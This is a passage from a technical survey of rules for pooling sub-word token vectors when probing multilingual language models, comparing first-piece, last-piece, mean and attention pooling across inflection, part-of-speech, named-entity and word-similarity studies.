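A linear probe's score for the mean vector is the average of its scores for the pieces, here (1 − 2 + 1)/3 = 0. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines its mean-pooled linear probe as an average of this kind, over all the tokens of a prompt. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) does the same, and also displays each token's score as a heatmap. After training a probe on the mean vectors of words, a researcher can likewise apply it to each piece separately to find out which piece decided the label. With attention pooling, the word's score is a weighted average of the piece scores, here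 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.7.

Averaging therefore dilutes a signal present in only one piece. If one of $k$ pieces scores $s$ and the others score zero, the mean scores $s/k$. This has the same sign as $s$, so dilution alone doesn't cause errors. Errors occur when the other pieces have nonzero scores unrelated to the label, as *-nick* does here.

If only the last piece carries the signal, of size $s$, and every piece's score includes independent noise of typical size $\sigma$, last-piece pooling has a signal-to-noise ratio of $s/\sigma$. Averaging over $k$ pieces cuts the signal by a factor of $k$ but the noise only by $\sqrt{k}$, so the ratio falls to $s/(\sigma\sqrt{k})$, a loss of 42 percent for three pieces. If all the pieces hold the same signal, averaging instead raises the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. Whether the mean is better than a single piece therefore depends on how widely the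 model has spread the information. The noise in one word's pieces is probably not fully independent, which would make the gain from averaging smaller.

Bajwa and Poesio pooled over longer texts, and in their data on high-stakes requests, 53 percent of the tokens in a training example were formatting that was identical for both labels. They removed this formatting because it diluted the pooled signal. XLM-RoBERTa's standalone start marks can dilute a word's average in the same way.

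Kramár and colleagues avoid dilution in long prompts by scoring each token and keeping the highest score. The max rule for vectors instead combines the vectors before scoring, which can give a different result. In the example, the highest of the three piece scores is 1, while the max-pooled vector (2, 2) scores 0.

The identity fails for a probe with a hidden layer. For example, a hidden unit that computes $h_1 - h_2$ and replaces negative results with zero gives 1, 0 and 1 on the three pieces. These outputs average 2/3, but the unit gives 0 on the mean vector. Ács and colleagues used a probe with 50 such units, so their scores for the mean vector are not averages of the scores for the pieces.

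### Traces of the number of pieces

For a word with $k$ pieces, the sum is $k$ times the mean. If every word had the same number of pieces, a linear probe could do equally well with either by rescaling its weights. When the number varies, the probe can infer it from the sum. Suppose one coordinate is close to 5 in every hidden state. In the sum, it will be about 5 for an unsplit word, 10 for a word in two pieces and 15 for one in three. Since inflected forms tend to have more pieces, a probe for tense could beat chance partly by using this number.

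Dividing by $k$ removes this clue, but the average can still carry information about how many vectors went into it. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, averaged the word vectors of whole sentences and trained a classifier to sort the sentences into eight length bands. It was right 45 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for always choosing the most common band. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced the words with random ones, so the classifier wasn't relying mainly on particular words. Adi and colleagues found that the norm of the average vector shrinks as sentences get longer, because positive and negative values increasingly cancel out.

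The average of $k$ independent vectors of equal length, centred on zero, has about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of their length, which is 0.71 for two, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. The length therefore drops fastest over the numbers of pieces that most words have. The pieces of one word share a context, so averaging their vectors probably shrinks the length less than this. A linear probe can't calculate a vector's length, but a probe with a hidden layer can approximate it.

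First-piece and last-piece pooling don't combine vectors from different pieces, so neither effect arises. In BERT, the last piece can still show that a word is split, because its ## mark gives it a different vocabulary entry from the same string without the mark.

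## Choosing a rule for inflection, part of speech and named entities

How much the pooling rule matters depends on what the probe has to predict. For inflection, meaning the changes in a word's form that mark case, gender or tense, the choice of rule can determine whether a probe is nearly always right or mostly wrong. For part of speech, the rules usually differ by a point or two, except in Korean, where the difference is large. For named entities, the rules differ even less than they usually do for part of speech.

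Most of the evidence comes from Ács and colleagues, who compared nine rules in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Finnish, French, German, Japanese and Korean. Later work has extended their results to more languages and a few newer models, and has helped explain why some teams saw no effect.

### The nine-rule experiment

Ács and colleagues trained a separate probe on frozen hidden states from mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa for every combination of task, model and rule. Their 14 inflection tasks cover six languages. They exclude Chinese and Japanese, whose treebanks have no inflection labels, and Korean, whose treebank uses a different scheme. Each task has 2,000 training sentences and 200 test sentences, with one target word per sentence.

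The part-of-speech data cover all nine languages, with every word labelled in up to 2,000 test sentences. The paper's main text gives the training set size as up to 10,000 sentences, but the appendix gives 2,000. The named-entity data come from WikiAnn, an automatically labelled Wikipedia corpus, with 10,000 training sentences per language. All scores are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

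The full comparison uses only layer 6. Ács and colleagues chose it by averaging the layer numbers, weighted by the probe's accuracy at each layer, which nearly always gave a result close to 6. But the average would also be 6 if a probe did equally well at all 13 layers, from 0 to 12, so it doesn't show that layer 6 is the best one. Layer 6 is still a reasonable place to compare the rules.

The table averages their scores over the 14 inflection tasks and, for the other two properties, over the nine languages.

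| Rule | Inflection, mBERT | Inflection, XLM-R | Part of speech, mBERT | Part of speech, XLM-R | Entities, mBERT | Entities, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72.0 | 74.7 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| Last | 87.0 | 87.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 92.1 | 89.4 |
| Last two | 85.9 | 87.2 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 |
| First plus last | 85.6 | 87.5 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 92.7 | 90.3 |
| Sum | 84.5 | 87.1 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 92.6 | 90.1 |
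| Max | 84.3 | 87.3 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 92.5 | 89.9 |
| Mean | 84.8 | 86.7 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 92.7 | 90.3 |
| Attention | 87.5 | 88.2 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| LSTM | 85.6 | 86.6 | 96.2 | 96.7 | 92.7 | 90.4 |

### Inflection

For inflection, using the first piece is about 12 points worse than the next-worst rule with either model. The other eight rules are within 3.2 points of one another with mBERT and within 1.6 with XLM-RoBERTa, so avoiding the first piece matters much more than choosing among the others. These figures are averages, however, and results differ widely between tasks.

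| Task (number of labels) | mBERT first | mBERT last | mBERT mean | XLM-R first | XLM-R last | XLM-R mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic noun case (3) | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 74.5 | 79.3 |
| Arabic adjective gender (2) | 93.3 | 97.3 | 98.2 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| Czech adjective gender (3) | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 41.6 | 73.5 | 63.2 |
| Czech noun gender (3) | 61.7 | 77.4 | 74.8 | 69.3 | 84.1 | 81.1 |
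| English verb form (4) | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| Finnish noun case (12) | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 49.6 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| Finnish verb form (3) | 74.6 | 92.5 | 90.9 | 88.6 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| French adjective gender (2) | 87.7 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 83.2 | 92.0 | 88.7 |
| French noun gender (2) | 88.3 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 95.2 |
| French verb form (3) | 95.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
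| German noun case (4) | 63.2 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 64.7 | 71.8 | 74.2 |
| German adjective gender (3) | 58.9 | 77.9 | 71.6 | 54.7 | 74.6 | 71.8 |
| German noun gender (3) | 60.5 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 61.2 | 84.4 | 85.1 |
| German verb form (3) | 89.2 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 90.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 |

The largest gap is for Finnish case. Finnish marks case with endings, so *talo* is "house", *talossa* "in the house" and *talosta* "from the house". If the tokenizer splits off the ending, the last piece contains the letters that identify the case, while the first piece may be *talo* in all three. With mBERT, the first piece gives 33.0 percent accuracy, the last 90.7 and attention pooling 93.9.

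The first piece still does better than guessing. Ács and colleagues capped the most common label at three times the frequency of the rarest, so always choosing the most common of the 12 cases would be right at most 21 percent of the time. The first piece therefore has some information about the case by layer 6. Part of it may come from other words, since a Finnish adjective takes the same case as its noun.

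Czech adjectives show a similar pattern. Their endings follow the gender of the noun, as in *nový dům* (new house, masculine), *nová kniha* (new book, feminine) and *nové město* (new town, neuter). With mBERT, the first piece gives 41.5 percent accuracy, not much better than the third expected from random guessing, and the last gives 77.1. Taking the mean, which mixes the ending with the rest of the word, lowers accuracy by 14 points to 63.0. With XLM-RoBERTa, this task accounts for the whole advantage of the last piece over the mean. Over the other 13 tasks, the two rules are within a tenth of a point of each other.

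The end of a word can also be informative when it isn't an inflection. For example, the final part of a German noun often indicates its gender, which is fixed. Nouns in *-ung* are feminine, nouns in *-chen* are neuter, and a compound takes the gender of its last component. Using the last piece instead of the first raises the score on German noun gender by 18.6 points with mBERT and 23.2 with XLM-RoBERTa.

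The position of the marking does not fully explain which piece works best. For French noun gender, the last piece is 8.4 points better with mBERT but only 0.2 points better with XLM-RoBERTa. The two models split words differently and may also move information between pieces differently.

### The Arabic exception and the missing prefixes

The first piece beats the last in only one of the 14 tasks, Arabic noun case, and it does so with both models. Ács and colleagues suggest that this is because modern Arabic often drops its case endings. The best remaining clue may then be the preceding word, especially if it is a preposition, and the first piece is closest to that word.

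The 2023 study by Acs and colleagues supports part of this explanation. They masked words in different combinations and used Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among its contributors, to estimate how much the probe relied on each position in the sentence. For Arabic noun case, the preceding word contributed more than the noun itself.

But they found the same for German noun case, where the preceding word is typically an article, and in the 2021 results the last piece of German nouns clearly beats the first. So a clue in the preceding word is not enough to make the first piece better. It is also unclear why being next to that word should help, since attention lets every piece use it directly. The end of a German noun may help with interpreting the article by indicating the noun's gender. *Der* is nominative before a masculine singular noun but dative or genitive before a feminine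 one, so a probe needs to know the gender as well as the article.

A language that marks grammar at the front of the word would test this explanation better. Swahili does this for number, with *mtoto* for "child" and *watoto* for "children". If the position of the marking explains the result, the first piece should work best there. Ács and colleagues had no probing data for a strongly prefixing language and name Swahili and Indonesian as languages to try. Their results therefore support using the last piece only for languages that inflect with endings.

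### How large a gap has to be

With only 200 test words per task, some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. If a probe's true accuracy is *p* and the test set has *n* words, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 2.1 points at 90 percent accuracy and 3.1 points at 75 percent. Averaging three seeds reduces the randomness from training the probe, but it does not help with the choice of test words, because all three runs use the same ones. The seeds themselves can also vary considerably: Ács and colleagues report standard deviations of up to 6 points for inflection.

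When two rules are tested on the same words, only the words on which one rule is right and the other wrong affect the gap. If these make up a share *d* of the test set and the gap is Δ, then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

If the two rules disagree in this way on 10 percent of the words, the standard error of the gap between them is about 2.2 points, so a gap on a single task has to exceed roughly 4.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

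The Finnish and Czech gaps are far larger than that, but the Arabic exception is not. It is 3.2 points with mBERT and 2.6 with XLM-RoBERTa. Both models were tested on the same sentences, so their agreement adds little evidence for the exception.

The advantage of attention over the last piece is also uncertain. Attention has the highest average for inflection, but its lead over the last piece is only 0.5 points with mBERT and 0.9 with XLM-RoBERTa. With mBERT, it wins on 7 of the 14 tasks. In Ács and colleagues' significance tests across the tasks, attention was significantly better than only a few of the other rules. For a language that inflects with endings, the last piece is therefore a good default that needs no training. Attention is more useful when the researcher doesn't know where the language marks the property.

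### Rankings that change with the rule

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether mBERT encodes case better in Finnish or in Arabic. With the first piece, accuracy is 33.0 for Finnish and 76.5 for Arabic. With the last piece, it is 90.7 for Finnish and 73.3 for Arabic. Both gaps are too large to be chance, and a researcher who used only the first piece would get the order wrong. Raw accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison under any rule, because the Finnish task has 12 labels and the Arabic task has only three.

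The pooling rule can also change comparisons within one language. With the last piece, mBERT scores nearly the same on the gender of Czech nouns (77.4) and Czech adjectives (77.1). With the mean, it scores 74.8 on nouns and 63.0 on adjectives, which could suggest that it handles a noun's own gender better than agreement.

The rule can also change which model looks better. For French noun gender, mBERT scores 96.7 to XLM-RoBERTa's 93.5 with the last piece, but 88.3 to 93.3 with the first. With 200 test words, neither lead is large enough to be certain. Still, a paper that reported only one rule could have presented its result as a difference between the models.

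XLM-RoBERTa has a higher average than mBERT across all 14 tasks under every rule, but Ács and colleagues found the difference statistically significant only for the sum and the max. Its lead is nearly 3 points under those two rules and 0.3 points with the last piece. The choice of rule therefore determines whether XLM-RoBERTa appears to encode inflection better than mBERT or about equally well.

### Part of speech

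For part-of-speech tagging, the first piece is again the worst choice on average, but most of its deficit comes from Korean. With mBERT, it scores 84.8 on Korean, while the last piece scores 93.6. The average gap over the other eight languages is about 0.2 points. The English scores, 95.5 and 95.7, differ by less than the variation of up to half a point that Ács and colleagues allow for between seeds.

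They do not explain the Korean result. One possible reason is that Korean attaches particles and endings to a stem, and some of these change the word's role in the sentence. The ending *-gi*, for instance, turns a verb into a noun. The stem alone would then often be a poor guide to the label.

With XLM-RoBERTa, the first piece is 2.7 points worse than the last in Chinese and 1.4 points worse in Japanese. With mBERT, the differences are zero in Chinese and 0.2 points in Japanese. This is consistent with XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer, which usually produces an empty start mark as the first piece in these languages.

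The gap between first and last can depend heavily on the property being probed. In Finnish with mBERT, it is 57.7 points for noun case and 0.1 points for part of speech. The inflection task has more split words, but mBERT also splits two-thirds of the words in running Finnish text, so the split rate cannot explain such a large difference. More likely, both ends of a word help identify its part of speech. *Talo* is a noun whatever its case, and a case ending rules out most verbs.

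Using more than one piece works better than using the first or last piece alone, as expected if both ends help. On Finnish part of speech, the first and last pieces each score about 90 alone, the last two pieces together score 91.6, and the LSTM scores 92.3. Across the nine languages, the LSTM has the highest average with both models, and the last piece is the second-worst rule.

Ács and colleagues suggest that the LSTM does well because part-of-speech tagging is a more complex task that needs more trainable parameters. Judging by their scores, this seems to be only a small part of the reason. The mean adds no parameters, yet with either model it achieves about 60 percent of the LSTM's gain over the last piece. Most of the benefit seems to come from using the whole word. The mean is therefore a sensible first choice for part of speech, since the LSTM scores only 0.1 to 0.2 points higher on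 average.

### Named entities

For named entities, the order reverses, and the first piece beats the last in all nine languages with both models, but only by 0.1 to 0.7 points. The best and worst of the nine rules mostly differ by about a point or less. The largest difference is 1.8 points, for Korean with XLM-RoBERTa.

Each gap is small, but such a consistent direction is unlikely to be chance. This may be because names often begin with their most distinctive part and any ending comes later. Every piece can also draw on the surrounding words, which help to identify a name. WikiAnn's automatic labels contain some errors, which could hide small differences between the rules.

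For named entities, the choice of model matters more than the rule. mBERT beats XLM-RoBERTa in every language, by an average of 2 to 3 points. Any of the nine rules would lead to that conclusion, so a researcher who probes only for named entities can safely use the mean or even the first piece.

### More languages and newer models

Acs and colleagues (2023) studied 247 inflection tasks in 42 languages, again with mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. For each task, they compared only the first and last pieces and chose whichever did better on the development data, which was the last piece in 98 percent of the tasks. They used a weighted sum of all the layers, so the preference for the last piece isn't specific to layer 6.

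They also trained a small recurrent network that read each sentence character by character. For this network, the last character of the word worked better than the first in 82 percent of the tasks. Since the network is not a BERT model and had no pre-training, the result suggests that the preference for the end of the word comes at least partly from the languages themselves.

The 98 percent figure counts wins and does not show how large they were. It also depends on the choice of languages. Slavic languages, which rely heavily on inflectional endings, provide almost a third of the tasks, and most of the rest come from other European languages. A sample with many Bantu languages, such as Swahili, could give a very different percentage.

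Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, used 43 of these tasks in 17 languages to probe two other models. The input to mT5 is ordinary sub-word pieces, while the input to ByT5 is single bytes, so nearly every word is split. In both models, the last piece gave higher accuracy than the mean of the pieces, reaching 82.57 percent for mT5 and 82.86 percent for ByT5, so its advantage extends beyond the two models in the 2021 study.

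Not every study of mBERT favours the last piece. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, trained linear probes to predict part of speech and all inflectional features at once in seven languages, including Finnish, Korean and Turkish. In their exploratory tests, summing the pieces worked best. The sum did about as well as the mean on the real task but had higher selectivity, which is the real-task score minus the score on a control task with random labels.

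They give no figures for these tests, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Their probes also labelled every word in running text, where fewer words are split than in a set of inflection targets, and the labels included part of speech. Both differences would make the last piece a less obvious choice than in the 14 inflection tasks.

### Events and training in another language

Event detection depends more on a word's stem than on its ending, so the best piece for it should often differ from the best one for inflection. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with five rules and the large version of XLM-RoBERTa. Unlike a probing study, theirs fine-tuned the model, training its weights along with the classifier. They trained on English and tested on other languages without further training. They report F1, which combines the share of detected events that are correct with the share of actual events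 that are detected.

In Korean, the first piece scored 65.4 on one data set and the last piece scored 40.4, whereas the last piece was far better for part of speech. Researchers may therefore need opposite rules for the same kind of word, depending on whether they want its meaning or its grammar.

In Arabic, the first piece was the worst of the five rules on all three data sets, because it is often a conjunction, a preposition or the article. On one data set, it scored 42.0, compared with 58.0 for attention pooling. To check this explanation, Agarwal and colleagues used a tool for analysing Arabic words to find the first piece that overlaps the stem. They kept the classifier trained on English first pieces but gave it this piece instead of the word's first piece. The average score over the three data sets rose from 49.9 to 62.6, close to the 63.6 for attention pooling.

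The languages with the most pieces per word tended to show the largest differences between rules, but there were exceptions. Event words in Polish and Arabic had about the same number of pieces, yet the best and worst rules differed by only 2.1 points in Polish. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this is because the form of a Polish ending depends on the stem, so the ending's vector keeps more information about the stem. A Turkish ending such as *-m*, which marks the first person, attaches to many words, so its vector may hold little information about any of them. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

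The gap between the best and worst rules shrank sharply when training and testing used the same language, from 16.0 to 2.5 points for Arabic and from 25.0 to 3.3 for Korean. Arabic and Korean words were split just as often as before, so splitting alone does not cause the large gaps. A model trained on Arabic can learn to collect the stem's meaning in whichever piece the classifier uses, while one trained on English has learned to do this only for English words.

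With training in English, attention averaged 68.1 over all the data sets, compared with 66.0 for the first piece, 64.5 for the mean and 63.7 for the last piece. Attention is the safest of the five rules when a classifier has to work in languages it was not trained on.

### Why the parsing teams saw no difference

Fine-tuning also helps explain the early reports that the rule makes no difference. Kondratyuk and Straka (2019), in *75 Languages, 1 Model*, fine-tuned mBERT on 124 treebanks to predict part of speech, inflectional features, dictionary forms and parse trees. They used each word's first piece and say in a footnote, without giving scores, that the last piece, the max and the average were no better or worse.

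Their treebanks include Czech and many other languages with rich inflection, so easy languages don't explain the result. In the largest Czech treebank, their model predicted all of a word's inflectional features correctly for 96.85 percent of words, using only the first piece. The frozen first piece in mBERT gave 41.5 percent for the gender of Czech adjectives alone. The two tests use very different words and amounts of training data, but they show that a fine-tuned first piece can hold information that a frozen one mostly lacks.

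The other report has a narrower basis, a brief trial on English alone, where mBERT splits about one word in seven. Kitaev, Cao and Klein (2018), in *Multilingual Constituency Parsing with Self-Attention and Pre-Training*, used the last piece and mention that alternatives such as the first had no substantial effect on parsing accuracy. Acs and colleagues later mistakenly described this as a finding for many languages. Kitaev and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT and added two attention layers on top. Those layers received one vector per word, so they could not recover a discarded piece, but fine-tuning could teach BERT to move the information into the last piece first.

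Toshniwal and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned models using English words and phrases. With frozen models, the best way to pool depended on the task, and fine-tuning made the choice matter much less. The parsing results are therefore compatible with the large gaps in probing, and they do not justify using the first piece to probe a frozen model.

The most extensive test with fine-tuned models is on Latin, which marks case, number and person with endings. In *LAMB* (2026), McCarthy compared the first piece, the last piece and attention in 15 models, including several based on ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT. He also varied the learning rate and other training settings. The rule had no detectable overall effect on part of speech, but it did affect inflectional features, by an amount that differed between models. For named entities, McCarthy analysed only the models built for Latin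 and found an effect for place names and for poetry, which was not in the training data, but not for the other measures.

For inflectional features, the best combination of settings used attention for eight of the 15 models, the last piece for five and the first for two. The rule did not noticeably change which features were hardest to predict, although it did in the frozen comparison of Finnish and Arabic case. The training settings generally mattered more than the rule.

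McCarthy also cites a 2025 study of Latin models by Hudspeth and colleagues, who fine-tuned their models and tested them on texts unlike the training data. For inflectional features, the last piece averaged 80.16, the first 79.36 and the mean 77.64. After fine-tuning, then, the first and last pieces were less than a point apart, even in a language with as many endings as Latin. For named entities, the last piece scored 38.39 and the first 35.50, so the first piece's small advantage on WikiAnn does not hold everywhere.

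## Choosing a rule for word meaning

Word meaning, like event detection, depends more on a word's stem than on its ending. The last piece, the best simple choice for most inflection tasks, should therefore work less well for meaning. The first piece isn't an obvious replacement, because tokenizers often cut through the stem, as in *picnicked* and *pineapples*. Using all the pieces seems safer, and most of the evidence supports it, but that evidence comes mainly from tests that don't use a probe.

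### Similarity scores and trained probes

Researchers who study word meaning often compare vectors directly instead of training a classifier. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The researcher calculates it for many pairs of words and checks whether the pairs come out in the same order as in a reference, such as human ratings. Spearman's correlation measures the agreement between the two orders. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

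A pooling rule can do badly on a cosine similarity test and still work well with a probe. Suppose the vectors of all split words contain the same extra component $d$. A linear probe can learn weights $w$ for which $w \cdot d = 0$, so the component doesn't affect its decisions. Cosine similarity has no weights to adjust, so the component makes all split words look alike. Sum and mean pooling can give different results with a probe, but they always give the same cosine similarity, because dividing a vector by the number of pieces changes only its length.

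A probe can also score well when the vectors contain no meaning. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) used four tasks based on similarity and one with a trained classifier, which had to decide whether two words were synonyms, opposites, a kind and its category, a part and its whole, or unrelated. The five answers were equally common, so guessing would score 20 percent. With random vectors in place of BERT's, the classifier still scored 47.3 percent in English and 51.2 percent in German, probably by remembering which answers went with particular words in training. In a similarity test, random vectors would give a correlation near zero.

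### The first comparisons

Vulić and colleagues always averaged a word's pieces. They varied only whether the average included the special markers at the start and end of the input, and leaving them out worked better in every language they tested.

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, compared the mean, the max, the min (the smallest value of each coordinate) and the last piece as rules for pooling a word's pieces. They pooled the pieces in each sentence they collected for a word, then combined the results into a single vector. For every model they tested, including the causal model GPT-2, the mean gave the highest correlations with human ratings on all four of their sets of word pairs.

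This is weaker support for the mean than it appears, because few of the word pairs contain a split word. Garí Soler and colleagues later found that, in two of the four sets, BERT splits neither word in most pairs: 96 percent in SimLex-999 and 95 percent in WS353. All four rules give the same result for these pairs, so the comparison on SimLex-999 depends on about 40 of its 999 pairs.

When Bommasani and colleagues increased the total number of sentences for their 2,005 words from 10,000 to a million, BERT's correlation on the smallest set rose from 0.52 to 0.72. A comparison of pooling rules for meaning should therefore use the same sentences for every rule.

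### Word pairs sorted by splitting

Garí Soler and colleagues built SPLIT-SIM, a data set with enough split words for a proper comparison. It has about 100,000 pairs of English words. BERT's tokenizer splits neither word in a third of the pairs, one word in another third, and both words in the rest. The researchers separated nouns from verbs, and words with one sense from words with several.

The reference scores come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns and verbs in hierarchies from general to specific. The Wu-Palmer measure scores two senses by how far down the hierarchy they have a category in common:

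$$\mathrm{sim}(s_1,s_2) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(c)}{\mathrm{depth}(s_1)+\mathrm{depth}(s_2)}$$

Here $c$ is the most specific category that covers both senses. *Accordion* and *guitar* are both musical instruments and score 0.80. If a word has several senses, the score comes from the best-matching pair of senses. The measure is only a rough substitute for human judgement. On SimLex-999, it correlates with people's ratings at 0.55 for nouns and 0.39 for verbs.

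Garí Soler and colleagues computed each word's vector by averaging over ten web sentences that contained its dictionary form. The results may therefore not carry over to inflected forms such as *picnicked*. They tested BERT; ELECTRA, which has BERT's design and tokenizer but different training; and XLNet, which has its own tokenizer. They also tested CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that builds one vector per word from its characters. It is a useful control because it has no sub-word pieces to pool.

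They compared the mean, the length-weighted mean and the longest piece. These are the correlations for pairs in which BERT's tokenizer splits both words, or XLNet's does in the XLNet columns:

| Words | BERT mean | BERT weighted | BERT longest | ELECTRA mean | ELECTRA weighted | ELECTRA longest | XLNet mean | XLNet weighted | XLNet longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, one sense | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
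| Verbs, one sense | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Nouns, several senses | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Verbs, several senses | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The mean is best in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the length-weighted mean is slightly ahead in the other two. Using the longest piece is always worst, by a wide margin in BERT and a small margin in XLNet. The mean was also the best rule overall when Garí Soler and colleagues replaced the WordNet scores with similarities from fastText, an older set of word vectors.

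They didn't test the last piece or the max because Bommasani and colleagues had found that the mean worked better, so the case against using the last piece still depends on the earlier datasets, which have few split words. They didn't test the first piece either.

Another of their experiments suggests that the end of a word matters for its meaning. They took words without prefixes or suffixes and left either the first or the last piece out of BERT's average. The correlation was higher without the first piece in eight of twelve comparisons, higher without the last in three, and the same in one. The first piece is also the longest in 56 to 60 percent of the split words, so the length-based rules often give the most weight to a piece that seems to contribute little, which helps explain why they did poorly.

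Where the tokenizer splits a word also matters. BERT splits *saltshaker* into *salts*, *-hak* and *-er*, which breaks up *shake*. Correlations were usually higher when the tokenizer left the roots intact. For pairs of split nouns with several senses, BERT's correlation was 0.52 with intact roots and 0.38 without, but for nouns with one sense it was lower with intact roots (0.35) than without (0.40).

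Changing the tokenizer of a trained model did not help. Garí Soler and colleagues tried FLOTA, a method that favours long pieces and sometimes drops the rest of a word, and BERT's correlations fell. They fell even for words that FLOTA kept complete, probably because BERT had not seen words divided this way in training.

*One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) cites the result for the mean and notes that researchers had not systematically tested different input formats, such as a space before the word or a short prompt around it, for text embedding models.

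### Whether split words have worse vectors

If split words have worse vectors even under the best rule, a study of meaning will underestimate how well a model represents them. Comparing pairs with and without split words doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because split words also tend to be rarer. Among nouns with one sense, the words in unsplit pairs are typically about 160 times as frequent as those in pairs of two split words. Garí Soler and colleagues therefore made a smaller set from words in a narrow frequency band, which reduced the ratio to about four. The table gives correlations under mean pooling for all pairs and for this balanced set. Pairs are grouped by how each model's own tokenizer splits the words, or by how BERT's does in the case of CharacterBERT.

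| Words | Split words in pair | BERT, all | BERT, balanced | XLNet, all | XLNet, balanced | CharacterBERT, all | CharacterBERT, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, one sense | 0 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| | 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| | 2 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Verbs, one sense | 0 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
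| | 1 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| | 2 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Nouns, several senses | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| | 1 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| | 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Verbs, several senses | 0 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| | 1 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| | 2 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

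In three of the four groups, the correlation is lower for split words, and balancing the frequencies doesn't remove the effect. Garí Soler and colleagues conclude that splitting harms the representation of many words. But in the balanced set, the correlations for CharacterBERT, which splits no words, fall about as much as BERT's on the words that BERT would split. For nouns with one sense, CharacterBERT's correlation drops from 0.52 to 0.47 and BERT's from 0.52 to 0.44. Some of the decline must therefore come from the words themselves, or from how well WordNet scores them. In the full set, CharacterBERT never does significantly worse on pairs of words that BERT would split than on pairs that BERT would leave whole, so some harm from splitting remains plausible.

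Nouns with several senses are the exception, with correlations about as high or higher for split words as for unsplit ones. CharacterBERT shows the same pattern, so here too the words probably matter more than the splitting. The exception also depends on the reference scores. With scores from fastText, BERT's correlation for these nouns is 0.52 for unsplit pairs and 0.49 for pairs of split words.

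Pairs with one split word often do worst in the full set. Their words differ most in frequency, and only one of the two vectors is an average of pieces. In the balanced set, where the frequencies are closer, these pairs mostly do better than pairs of two split words.

### Inflated similarity between split words

Garí Soler and colleagues found that cosine similarities are clearly higher when both words in a pair are split than when only one or neither is, although the WordNet scores have the same distribution in all three groups. A cosine that is high for two unsplit words can therefore be ordinary for two split words.

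Averaging can itself raise the cosine similarity between unrelated words. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the vectors in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 are not spread evenly in all directions at any layer. Suppose each piece's vector is the sum of a component common to all pieces and an equally long component of its own, unrelated to the others. Two such vectors have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Averaging three pieces keeps the common component but reduces the squared length of the rest to a third, so the cosine between two such averages is about 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

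This can't be the full explanation. The same calculation gives a higher similarity for one split and one unsplit word (0.61) than for two unsplit words, but in the data mixed pairs tend to have the lowest similarities. Garí Soler and colleagues suggest that pieces from inside words resemble one another because they occur in similar surroundings. In BERT's lookup table, however, random pairs of such pieces have an average cosine of 0.46, only slightly above the 0.44 for other pairs. CharacterBERT also gives higher similarities to pairs of words that BERT splits, even though it has no pieces to average. Rare words may have more similar vectors regardless of the tokenizer.

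Whatever the cause, the inflation can ruin a study that puts all its pairs into one ranking. Suppose a researcher has four pairs:

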